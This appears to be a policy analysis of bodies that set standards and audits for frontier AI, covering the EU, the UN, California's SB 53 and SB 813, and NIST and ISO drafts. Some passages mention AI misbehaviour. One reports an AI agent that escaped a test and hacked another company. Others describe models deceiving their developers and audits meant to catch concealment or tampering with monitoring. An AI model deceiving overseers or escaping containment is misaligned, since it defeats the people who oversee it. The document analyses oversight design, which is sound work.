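| Funding | Left open | Left open | Someone other than the audited company, at the higher levels |
| Access to information | Documents, model internals and versions without safeguards, if providers commit to this | Regular talks with industry; up to three experts with outside ties per working group | Set by four levels of assurance |
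| Appeal | Left open | States can add dissenting footnotes or vote to change the text | Companies can correct factual errors |
| Review or closure | Yearly updates to the standards; no end date for the taskforce | Fixed terms for members; no end date for the panel | Findings lapse when their main assumptions no longer hold |

### The EU taskforce

The taskforce's standards would aim for evaluation results that are true of the system as tested, hold outside the test, and can be reproduced by other researchers. They would also aim for evaluations that other organisations can run on their own equipment.

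Paskov and colleagues suggest two bodies that could host the taskforce, both created by the AI Act. One is a scientific panel whose members must be independent of AI companies. The other is an advisory forum, which can include people from industry and has the standards body CEN as a permanent member. The forum may also set up temporary sub-groups, one of which could fully qualify as a temporary working group and might pass its draft to CEN.

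The taskforce would approve outside evaluators and audit evaluations, including those by the AI Office. A legal review would find a problem with the scientific panel delegating this work. Paskov and colleagues identify only one of the panel's tasks under the Act that it could delegate to the taskforce, which is helping to develop evaluation tools and methods. Approving evaluators isn't among the panel's tasks. The panel also exists partly to support the AI Office, which makes it awkward for the panel to audit that office.

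A taskforce that only drafted standards would fit the Act better. It would also have less need for an appeals process, because it couldn't put an evaluator out of business.

Paskov and colleagues acknowledge that the taskforce could do harm. Extra procedures might discourage new evaluators from entering a field short of talent, and the existence of standards might persuade people that the risks are under control.

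### The UN panel

In March 2025 the UN circulated a first draft of its own plan, which called for 20 experts and an advisory committee of 40 people serving as individuals. Morse and colleagues propose giving those 40 seats to states instead. The experts would appoint four working groups, on capabilities and risks, effects on society, access to AI, and the UN's development goals. In total, 75 to 100 experts would produce eight working-group reports and updates a year, and one comprehensive report.

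The council of states could change the comprehensive report by a two-thirds vote. Morse and colleagues cite as precedents the 36-state council of the International Civil Aviation Organization and the 35-state board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. These bodies show that a few dozen states can oversee technical experts, but they are weaker support for letting states edit scientific findings. Governments have good reason to approve safety standards for aircraft or reactors, but a scientific report loses much of its value if readers suspect that governments rewrote it.

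A tabletop exercise also shows a gap in the voting rules. Suppose the experts conclude that a certain kind of model is too dangerous to release, and 14 of the 40 states object. Changing the passage and approving the report each take 27 votes, so the objectors can't change the passage and the other 26 states can't approve the report. Morse and colleagues call the experts' text the default for adoption but don't explain what happens in such a deadlock. The resolution could provide that the experts' text is published automatically if the council hasn't approved or amended it within 30 days.

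The General Assembly chose a simpler design in August 2025. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve as individuals for three years. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. The panel writes a yearly report that should be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and no council of states can amend the text.

This protects the findings from government influence better than the Oxford design would have, but it gives governments less of a stake in them. Morse and colleagues expected states to publicise and use a report they had approved. When the General Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026, the United States voted against them. A seat on a council might not have changed its vote, but political support was clearly a concern.

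### Four levels of assurance for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a whole company, using information the public can't see. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor checks one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might test only the public version of a model, which refuses dangerous requests, while employees use a version without safeguards.

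Their four AI assurance levels (AALs) tell readers how much an auditor was able to check:

| Level | Length and access | What it could still miss | Estimated cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions and some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already piloted |
| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to model internals, internal records and staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
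| AAL-3 | Several years; full access and authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The cost estimates are loose, and the dates for the two highest levels depend on large investments soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-4 might be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

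The levels make it harder to oversell a weak audit. A company with an AAL-1 audit can't imply that anyone looked for hidden training runs. But somebody has to stop auditors from claiming a level they didn't reach. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Congress created that board in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Accounting firms must register with it to audit a listed company, so a voluntary version for AI would have much less control over auditors.

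Pilots of the higher levels will be difficult to interpret because those levels are mainly meant to catch deception, and a company that volunteers for a pilot probably has little to hide. The organisers could ask a few employees to conceal a small training run and see whether the auditors find it. Brundage and colleagues list similar attacks on the verification system among the methods for AAL-4.

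### The California working group

California's government asked a group of experts for advice on regulating AI and then acted on it. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most advanced AI models, warning that it could give the public "a false sense of security", according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its mandate was to help the state develop "workable guardrails" based on an empirical analysis of the models' capabilities and risks, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*.

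The three leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Wiener, who had written SB 1047, said at a hearing, according to a CalMatters transcript, that the group included one of the bill's most vocal opponents. He probably meant Li, who had published an article against it. Her presence made the group's advice more credible to the governor, who had just vetoed the bill.

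*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 contributors, including the three leaders, and 24 outside reviewers. The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and collected comments through a five-question form, according to The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. The group received more than 60 responses, or about three per contributor. The first draft of the EU's general-purpose AI code had received about 27 responses per author.

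The final report came out on 17 June, 13 weeks after the draft. It summarises the main criticisms and lists the changes to each chapter, which is close to the kind of record the EU code lacked. But it doesn't attribute comments to anyone or explain why the group rejected particular ones.

At least one change matches a public comment. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, had pointed out that forcing companies to publish information might conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The final report discusses this and notes that courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose if the information is factual and uncontroversial.

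Strictly speaking, the group was an advisory panel, since it wrote eight principles and took no position on any bill. Legislators had to turn the principles into legal text, which they did in SB 53, a new bill by Wiener. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and the Office of the Governor of California (2025) cited the report in its announcement.

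| Recommendation | What SB 53 requires | What legislators removed or narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish information about safety, security and testing | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each new model | Assessments of models used internally go to the state in confidence |
| Use outside evaluators | Large developers describe how they use them | Independent audits from 2030 |
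| Protect whistleblowers | Protection for employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | Protection for contractors |
| Report harmful events | Developers report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public can report too | Some incidents count only if they cause actual harm |
| Set thresholds that can change | Duties start at 10²⁶ training operations and increase at $500 million in revenue; a state department reviews the definitions yearly | The Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a developer |

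The law departs from the report most clearly on thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues advised against relying on a company's general characteristics, such as its number of employees, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential and risky models. Under SB 53, a company that trains a very large model but earns less than $500 million a year is exempt from the heavier duties.

Legislators followed, perhaps too closely, the advice to start with a narrow definition of harmful events. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer outside tests designed to elicit deception. If an AI agent escapes from a test and hacks another company without hurting anyone, as happened in July 2026, its developer might not have to report the incident.

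Outside evaluation was the largest omission. In July 2025 the bill still required annual audits starting in 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that this date would give the young auditing industry time to grow. By September, legislators had dropped the audit requirement to satisfy opponents.

A weaker form of the recommendation became law a year later, in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813. The bill sets up a voluntary system of independent organisations to assess AI models. A state agency will set requirements for these organisations and convene working groups to help identify safety standards. Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the bill as enacting one of the panel's main recommendations. CIO Dive reported that Newsom signed a second bill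 the same day, creating a state registry of AI auditors.

Most of these ideas predated the group. SB 1047 would have required companies to disclose their safety practices, and Wiener had introduced SB 53 before the final report came out. The group's main contribution was probably political, because it gave Newsom expert support for signing a narrower law after he had vetoed a broader one.

### The climate disclosure task force

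The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures is a useful precedent because it finished its work and handed it over. In 2015 the G20 group of large economies asked the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, to look into climate risk. Investors couldn't easily compare companies' exposure to climate risk because companies reported it in different ways or not at all.

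The FSB created the task force that December, with Michael Bloomberg as chair. Its 32 members came from companies that would write the disclosures, such as banks and manufacturers, and from organisations that would use them, such as investors and credit-rating agencies. The task force published a draft in December 2016, took comments for 60 days, and issued its final recommendations in June 2017.

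The task force recommended 11 disclosures under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. For example, a company would describe how its strategy would hold up if the world limited warming to 2°C or less. The task force couldn't compel anyone to make these disclosures.

The FSB kept the task force going to promote the recommendations and track their use. The task force's last status report, from October 2023, covered more than 1,300 large companies. For 2022, 58 per cent of them made at least five of the 11 disclosures, up from 18 per cent for 2020, but only 4 per cent made all 11. By then some governments had turned the recommendations into law, including the UK, which had required its largest companies to follow them from April 2022.

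A permanent organization also took over the task force's recommendations and the job of checking their use. In November 2021 the IFRS Foundation, which oversees accounting standards used in most of the world, announced the International Sustainability Standards Board. The new board built the recommendations into its climate standard, IFRS S2, in June 2023. The FSB asked the foundation to take over monitoring companies' progress from 2024, and the task force disbanded in October 2023.

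AI groups can copy much of this. They can recruit people who write disclosures and people who read them, start with a voluntary text, and measure how many companies follow it. Some also have a convener with authority, as California's group did.

Other conditions are harder to reproduce. Listed companies already published annual reports, and regulators could punish false statements in them, so the task force only had to add a topic to existing reports. AI developers had no comparable reporting routine before laws such as SB 53. Investors who wanted climate information could also sell their shares in a company that withheld it, while most people affected by an AI model have no similar way to put pressure on its developer.

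The climate task force also had almost eight years, and a tonne of carbon dioxide meant the same in 2023 as in 2015. A test of AI capabilities can become outdated within months. The precedent therefore supports disclosure rules like those in SB 53 more than it supports a body that writes evaluation standards. Even for disclosure, it shows only that companies reported more, not that they reduced their risks.

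### Whether experts without a mandate should design public bodies

Unlike legislators, experts who propose a public body on their own initiative don't answer to voters for it, and they may benefit from their own design. An early version of California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if a private body had certified their models. The state's Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis that the bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of those bodies. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from Fathom and from METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models and could find work as auditors.

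The main reply is that a proposal has no force until someone with authority adopts it, and legislators often change what they receive. In August 2026 they removed a planned AI standards and safety commission from SB 813 and made clear that developers don't have to hire an auditor, according to a letter from BSA, a software industry association that welcomed both changes. Barring outside experts would also leave more of the drafting to lobbyists and to officials, who may know less about the technology, rather than to voters.

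That reply is convincing when the adopting body has the time and expertise to rewrite the design. It is weaker when the body must accept or reject the whole text, as the European Commission believed it had to with the general-purpose AI code. Even legislators who are free to make changes may start from the draft they are given and never consider a different kind of institution.

Experts can help most with deciding what information an institution should have access to, because few legislators know what an auditor needs to see inside an AI company. The institution's powers, funding and how its leaders are appointed are more political questions. For these, a working group without a mandate could describe two or three options with their drawbacks, and state which of its members' employers would gain from each.

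## How a draft becomes an adopted standard

California's expert group gave its report to a governor who had asked for it. Most temporary groups have to find somebody who wants their draft, and then hand it over in four steps:

1. Find a body that can adopt the text.
2. Rewrite the text in that body's format.
3. Give up control of the wording.
4. Agree who will maintain the document after the group closes.

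### What each step involves

A proposal for a new ISO project normally has to come from a national standards body or from an organisation with a formal link to the responsible committee, so a group can't simply submit its own draft. Several countries must also agree to provide experts, which means the group needs supporters in other countries before it finishes writing. It should check that the committee isn't already working on the subject, since members are unlikely to support a duplicate.

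To format its draft as a standard, the group has to decide what is compulsory. In ISO and IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. The invented 16-week group wrote that an evaluator "reports" the results of its stop test with any external off switch disabled. An evaluator who leaves out those results can claim to have followed the standard if it says "should report", but not if it says "shall report". Members who all accepted the original sentence might disagree about which of these to use.

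After the hand-off, the group's members can influence the text only as national experts or commenters. They also lose control over who can read it. ISO usually charges for its standards, so small companies may have to pay for a text that was free as a draft. A group can reduce this problem by publishing its own version under an open licence first. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, did this with its framework for reporting AI incidents.

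An ISO committee takes over maintenance when it adopts a project, but it receives the text without the discussions behind it. The invented group's editors answer questions for eight weeks after hand-off, which helps the committee get started but doesn't help at the first revision. It would help more if two or three of the group's members joined the committee's working group as experts.

### NIST's zero drafts

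In March 2025, NIST launched a pilot project to write drafts for standards bodies to take up. NIST says people involved in AI standards kept raising two problems that are hard to solve together: standards were needed quickly, and they required expertise from people who don't usually take part in standardisation. Under the pilot, anyone can comment by email or at a listening session. NIST then writes as thorough a draft as it can and proposes it to a standards body. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, describes the draft as entering the formal process "at an advanced stage".

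NIST proposed four topics and chose two after asking for comments: documentation of AI models and datasets, and testing, evaluation, verification and validation. It set aside the other two, a map of concepts for describing AI systems and technical measures against the risks of AI-generated content, but may return to them if it extends the project.

The testing outline came first. Digital Policy Alert dates the consultation from 15 July to 12 September 2025. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) prescribes no particular tests, because methods are changing too quickly to standardise. It is meant to help organisations choose a method and use the same words for it. "Evaluation" is the broadest term. "Verification" means checking a system against its specification, and "validation" means checking that it meets the needs of its intended use. For example, a chatbot that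 answers within two seconds, as its contract requires, passes verification. It may still fail validation if the customer's users mostly write in Spanish and the contract doesn't mention this.

Industry welcomed the approach. Richards (2025), in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, praised the process on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce as thoughtful and inclusive. TechNet (2025), an association of technology executives, supported a high-level standard that doesn't mandate methods. But it also asked NIST to:

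- move adversarial testing, in which evaluators try to make a system fail, from an appendix to the main text
- add a section on AI agents
- recommend monitoring after release
- supply a library of mathematically defined metrics
- add a scale for rating the severity of flaws.

The first three would fit into a general framework. The library would bring back much of the detail that NIST left out, and an ISO committee would have to agree on each metric. The library might be better as a separate document that can be updated more often.

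In July 2026, NIST's project page still listed only an outline for the testing standard. In August, NIST published a different draft on the same subject, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which it does not present as a zero draft. The framework describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment, and NIST asked for comments on its definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation. If these end up differing from the definitions in the zero draft, the ISO committee will have to deal with two sets of NIST definitions.

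### A documentation standard with few requirements

The documentation draft has advanced further. NIST published an outline in September 2025 and a full draft in July 2026, with comments due by 16 September. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) contains a seven-field template for datasets and an eight-field template for models. The model template covers identification, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance.

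Only identification is compulsory, so a company could follow the basic model template without publishing any test results. Amironesei and Dunietz kept the templates flexible so that they would work for every kind of organisation and model. Anyone can write a stricter "profile" for a particular use. A profile can make an optional field compulsory, but not the reverse. For example, a profile for medical AI could require the evaluation field.

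This should make the main text easier to agree on, because members who want different requirements can write different profiles. It also postpones the harder decisions. The draft includes a default profile with more detailed requirements, but an organisation can choose another, so buyers will need to ask which profile a company used to follow the standard.

NIST plans to send the final text to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. INCITS/AI will decide whether to propose it to SC 42, which can accept or reject the proposal. NIST doesn't expect to maintain the document afterwards.

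NIST has become more open about its future role. In the 2025 testing outline, it said it would have no more influence over the resulting standard than a typical contributor. In the 2026 documentation draft, Amironesei and Dunietz write that NIST expects to "contribute heavily" while remaining one contributor among many. The later description is more realistic and mostly good news for the recipient, because people who know the text will still be there to explain it. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) adds that NIST may use late comments in its contributions to the formal process.

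By early December 2026, 21 months into the pilot, NIST had not announced a final documentation draft, a full draft of the testing standard, or the handover of any work from the pilot.

Whether the pilot saves time depends on how the committee handles the draft. Under ISO and IEC's 36-month limit, a project that began in March 2025 would have until March 2028 to reach the approval stage. If NIST submitted its documentation draft in January 2027, the committee would have 14 months to reach that stage by the same date, including a 12-week vote on the proposal. That is possible if members accept most of the text. If they reopen it, the pilot will have delayed the standard, although comments from people who would never have joined a national delegation may still have improved it.

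### A consortium that depends on the government

The zero drafts also rely on input from a NIST consortium. NIST announced it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and it grew to more than 280 organisations. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST shared no public records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements.

On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and turned its attention to measurement, innovation and the adoption of US technology. The change followed the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and, a year earlier, the removal of "safety" from the name of the institute itself. The consortium now had six task groups:

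| Task group | Work |
|---|---|
| Testing zero draft | Help write the proposed standard on testing and evaluation |
| Annotation | Build tools for assessing the risks and effects of AI |
| Evaluation methods | Identify gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation |
| BENGAL | Reduce false information, data leaks and other faults in language models used for intelligence analysis |
| Documentation cards | Write templates for datasets, models, systems and tests |
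| Chemical and biological security | Share approaches to measurement and evaluation in this field |

NIST restarted the last group, and much of the technical work therefore survived the change of government. Measurement is useful both to an administration worried about safety and to one that mainly wants companies to adopt AI, so a group that develops tests is easier to keep than one that recommends restrictions.

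The interruption still slowed the work. In its *AI Consortium FAQs* from July 2026, NIST expected activities to resume "in earnest" that August, 11 months after comments on the testing outline had closed. The reorganisation may explain only part of that gap, but the group assigned to help write the draft could hardly make much progress before it was running.

Members must also sign an amended research agreement that allows them to make only a fixed public statement about the consortium, and NIST reviews opinion articles before publication. Individuals can't join. NIST selects qualified applicants in the order they apply, with no stated aim of balancing companies against universities or civil society. A consortium doesn't have to meet the rules for a voluntary consensus body, but these terms fit poorly with a project meant to broaden participation. Anyone can comment on the zero drafts, which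 partly makes up for these restrictions.

The names soon changed again. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* still used the name NIST AI Consortium when it reported plans for a Task Group 8 on monitoring and containing agents. By the time members of that group had commented on new federal guidance, ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* called the consortium the "NIST SI Consortium". In December, Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) found that some agencies still used "AI".

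This could cause a small problem for the zero drafts. NIST wrote the documentation draft to match ISO and IEC's conventions, and the draft takes its definition of "AI system" from their published vocabulary. If the final version has to use "super intelligence", SC 42 will need to change the term back. That is easy, but delegates from other countries might wonder how much the rest of the text also reflects one government's preferences.

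A group that depends on a government can prepare for a change in that government's priorities by publishing its work at every stage. NIST published its testing outline, so another organisation could finish the standard if NIST stopped. A group could also use its charter to name the organisation that would take over. Private funding would not remove the risk, because a foundation or company can change its priorities too.

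### From 29 data elements to 36

The OECD's framework for reporting AI incidents has already reached ISO and IEC. The OECD set up an expert group in January 2023, partly to define AI incidents and design a common way of reporting them. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) collected 88 possible criteria from four sources, including a database of AI incidents and an international portal for product recalls. It kept ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that supplied other essential details, producing a form with 29 fields.

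Seven fields are required: the title, a description, the AI system's connection with the incident, information about the person reporting it, supporting material, the severity, and the type of harm. The date, the country and the name of the AI system are optional. Members of the public can therefore report an incident without knowing which company's model was involved, but leaving out these details makes it harder to tell whether two reports describe the same event.

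At a spring 2025 meeting of SC 42, the OECD asked the subcommittee to turn the framework into an international standard. The subcommittee agreed, and the project became ISO/IEC 25870. The project dates below come from *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, a presentation by Garris, the project's editor.

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| OECD sets up its expert group | January 2023 | |
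| Members approve the framework | 13 December 2024 | About 23 months |
| ISO/IEC project starts | 6 July 2025 | 7 months |
| Target date for the standard | 19 October 2027 | 27 months |

The hand-off and the formal process would therefore add 34 months, longer than the OECD took to write the framework. To meet the target, the committee draft would have to go out by about 9 March 2027, because the committee consultation, the two later votes and publication take 32 weeks at their default lengths. Even then, there would be no time between stages to answer comments. The committee could gain some time by skipping a stage.

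The most important change so far is to the definition of an incident. The OECD distinguishes an incident, which leads to harm, from a hazard, which plausibly could. The ISO/IEC working draft counts both as incidents and specifically includes near misses. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, and a nurse notices in time. This is a hazard under the OECD's definitions but an incident under the draft standard.

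The project began with a narrower scope. ISO/IEC's *Data elements for reporting AI system incidents*, a catalogue entry from July 2025, covers only incidents "that have occurred", words that are no longer in the working draft. The broader definition is better for learning from mistakes, because an organisation can fix a fault before it hurts anyone. But a country that uses it will appear to have more incidents than one that uses the OECD's. Databases should keep the OECD's severity field, which separates hazards from incidents, so that researchers can still compare the counts.

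The working draft has 36 data elements in five categories, while the OECD framework had 29 in eight. Garris and his colleagues also compared the draft with reporting systems for medical devices, consumer products and cybersecurity, and with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. The comparison with cybersecurity systems responds to a weakness in the OECD framework. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's AI website, had warned that security specialists might not adopt the framework because it lacked information they need.

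The draft does not specify who must report an incident, to whom, or how serious an incident must be to require a report. Legislators in different countries have answered those questions differently, so settling them in the draft would probably have made agreement much harder. The standard can still make the reports comparable.

Two features of this hand-off are worth copying. First, Garris and his colleagues aim to keep the standard compatible with the OECD's framework, so an organisation that adopts the framework now shouldn't have to start again in 2027, which makes the 34 months less of a problem. Second, some of the same institutions took part in both efforts. Elham Tabassi of NIST co-chaired the OECD's expert group, and Garris uses a NIST address, so the ISO/IEC working group could ask people close to the original work what its drafters had meant.

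### Shorter routes to publication

ISO, IEC and CEN also publish documents that need less agreement than a full standard. A temporary group has four main options:

| Route | Who has to agree | Time | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Workshop Agreement (IWA) | Participants in an open workshop; no vote by national bodies | Can take less than a year | ISO publication, but not an International Standard; lasts at most six years |
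| ISO publicly available specification | More than half of the committee members who vote | One committee vote after drafting | Interim specification; lasts at most six years |
| Submission of an outside specification to JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee | The same two voting thresholds as for an ordinary enquiry draft | About 18 weeks of voting at the default lengths | Full International Standard |
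| CEN Workshop Agreement | Participants in an open workshop; no vote by national bodies | Often 10 to 12 months | CEN publication, but not a European Standard; lasts at most six years |

The phrase "publicly available specification" has different meanings in two of these routes. In ISO, it is a temporary document that a committee publishes when the market needs something quickly. In JTC 1, it is a finished specification from an outside organisation, which goes straight to the enquiry vote. Skipping the proposal vote and the committee consultation saves 20 of the 38 weeks that the votes and consultation usually take.

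Only JTC 1's route ends in a full standard, but the committee must first recognise the submitting organisation, and it looks for one that can maintain the specification. A group that will close in 16 weeks would have to work through an established organisation. The Linux Foundation's Joint Development Foundation, for example, used this route for SPDX, a format for listing software components. SPDX became an International Standard in 2021.

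ISO's net zero guidelines, IWA 42, show how quickly a workshop with many participants can produce a document. ISO published them at the COP27 climate conference in November 2022. They explain what companies, cities and other organisations should mean by "net zero" and how to pursue it. According to ISO, more than 1,200 people from over 100 countries took part.

Those figures describe only participation. The participants did not represent their countries, and no national body had to vote for the text, so a company that describes the guidelines as "agreed by 100 countries" is claiming too much. Fewer people might have drafted an International Standard, but two-thirds of the committee's participating members would have had to support it.

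The short route also postponed some of the work. In June 2024, ISO announced that it would develop the guidelines into an International Standard, which it planned to launch in November 2025. Even on that schedule, a full standard would have taken three years longer than the guidelines. Companies had the guidelines to use in the meantime, and the committee could learn from their experience.

For AI, workshop agreements suit methods that will soon need replacing. The invented group could publish its stop test this way, and the test would probably be out of date well before the six-year limit. The main danger is that buyers will see ISO's name on the cover and assume that national bodies approved the contents. Neither kind of workshop agreement gives a presumption of conformity with EU law.

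### How much a first draft decides

A working group that produces a polished draft can settle a lot before the formal committee meets, because it chooses the structure, terms and scope. Committee members then tend to comment on the existing text. Anyone who wants a different approach has to write an alternative and persuade the others to discard months of work.

NIST's original topic for a documentation standard could have included whole AI systems, but its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) narrowed the topic to datasets and models. The Center for Democracy & Technology objected that many of the most significant risks come from the way components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. For example, a chatbot might combine a well-documented model with a search tool that sends users'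 questions to another company, which the model's documentation would not reveal.

The July 2026 draft still leaves out whole systems. Amironesei and Dunietz say that documentation practices for systems are less mature and that a standard would have little literature to build on. They also found no principled way to include some components and not others, and they invite suggestions. The Center for Democracy & Technology had already identified several research frameworks for documenting systems, so their disagreement is partly about how much evidence a standard needs.

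NIST generally responds to worries about influence by saying that its drafts are only proposals, which "will likely still change" in the formal process. The history of ISO/IEC 25870 partly supports this. The working group made a fundamental change by broadening the definition of an incident, and it increased the number of data elements. But it also adopted compatibility with the OECD's framework as a guiding principle, so the original still limits what the standard can become. This is only one unfinished project, but it suggests that a committee will change a draft's contents more readily than its overall structure.

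National interests make some delegates more suspicious. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) told NIST that its work on such "pre-standards" was essential to maintaining US leadership in AI. A delegate from another country might reasonably see that as a reason to examine the draft more closely or to bring a rival one.

But somebody has to write the first draft, and a text that was open to public comment for two months is a better starting point than one a single company wrote in private. The risk is greatest when the committee doesn't know which alternatives the drafters rejected.

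In their advice to companies, Amironesei and Dunietz suggest that an organisation that asks for comments on its documentation can increase trust by explaining what it received, what it did in response and why. NIST could do the same for the zero draft by telling SC 42 that commenters asked for documentation of whole systems, listing the frameworks they proposed, and explaining why it left them out. The committee could then vote on the scope knowing what the draft omits, before its members spend a year editing the text.
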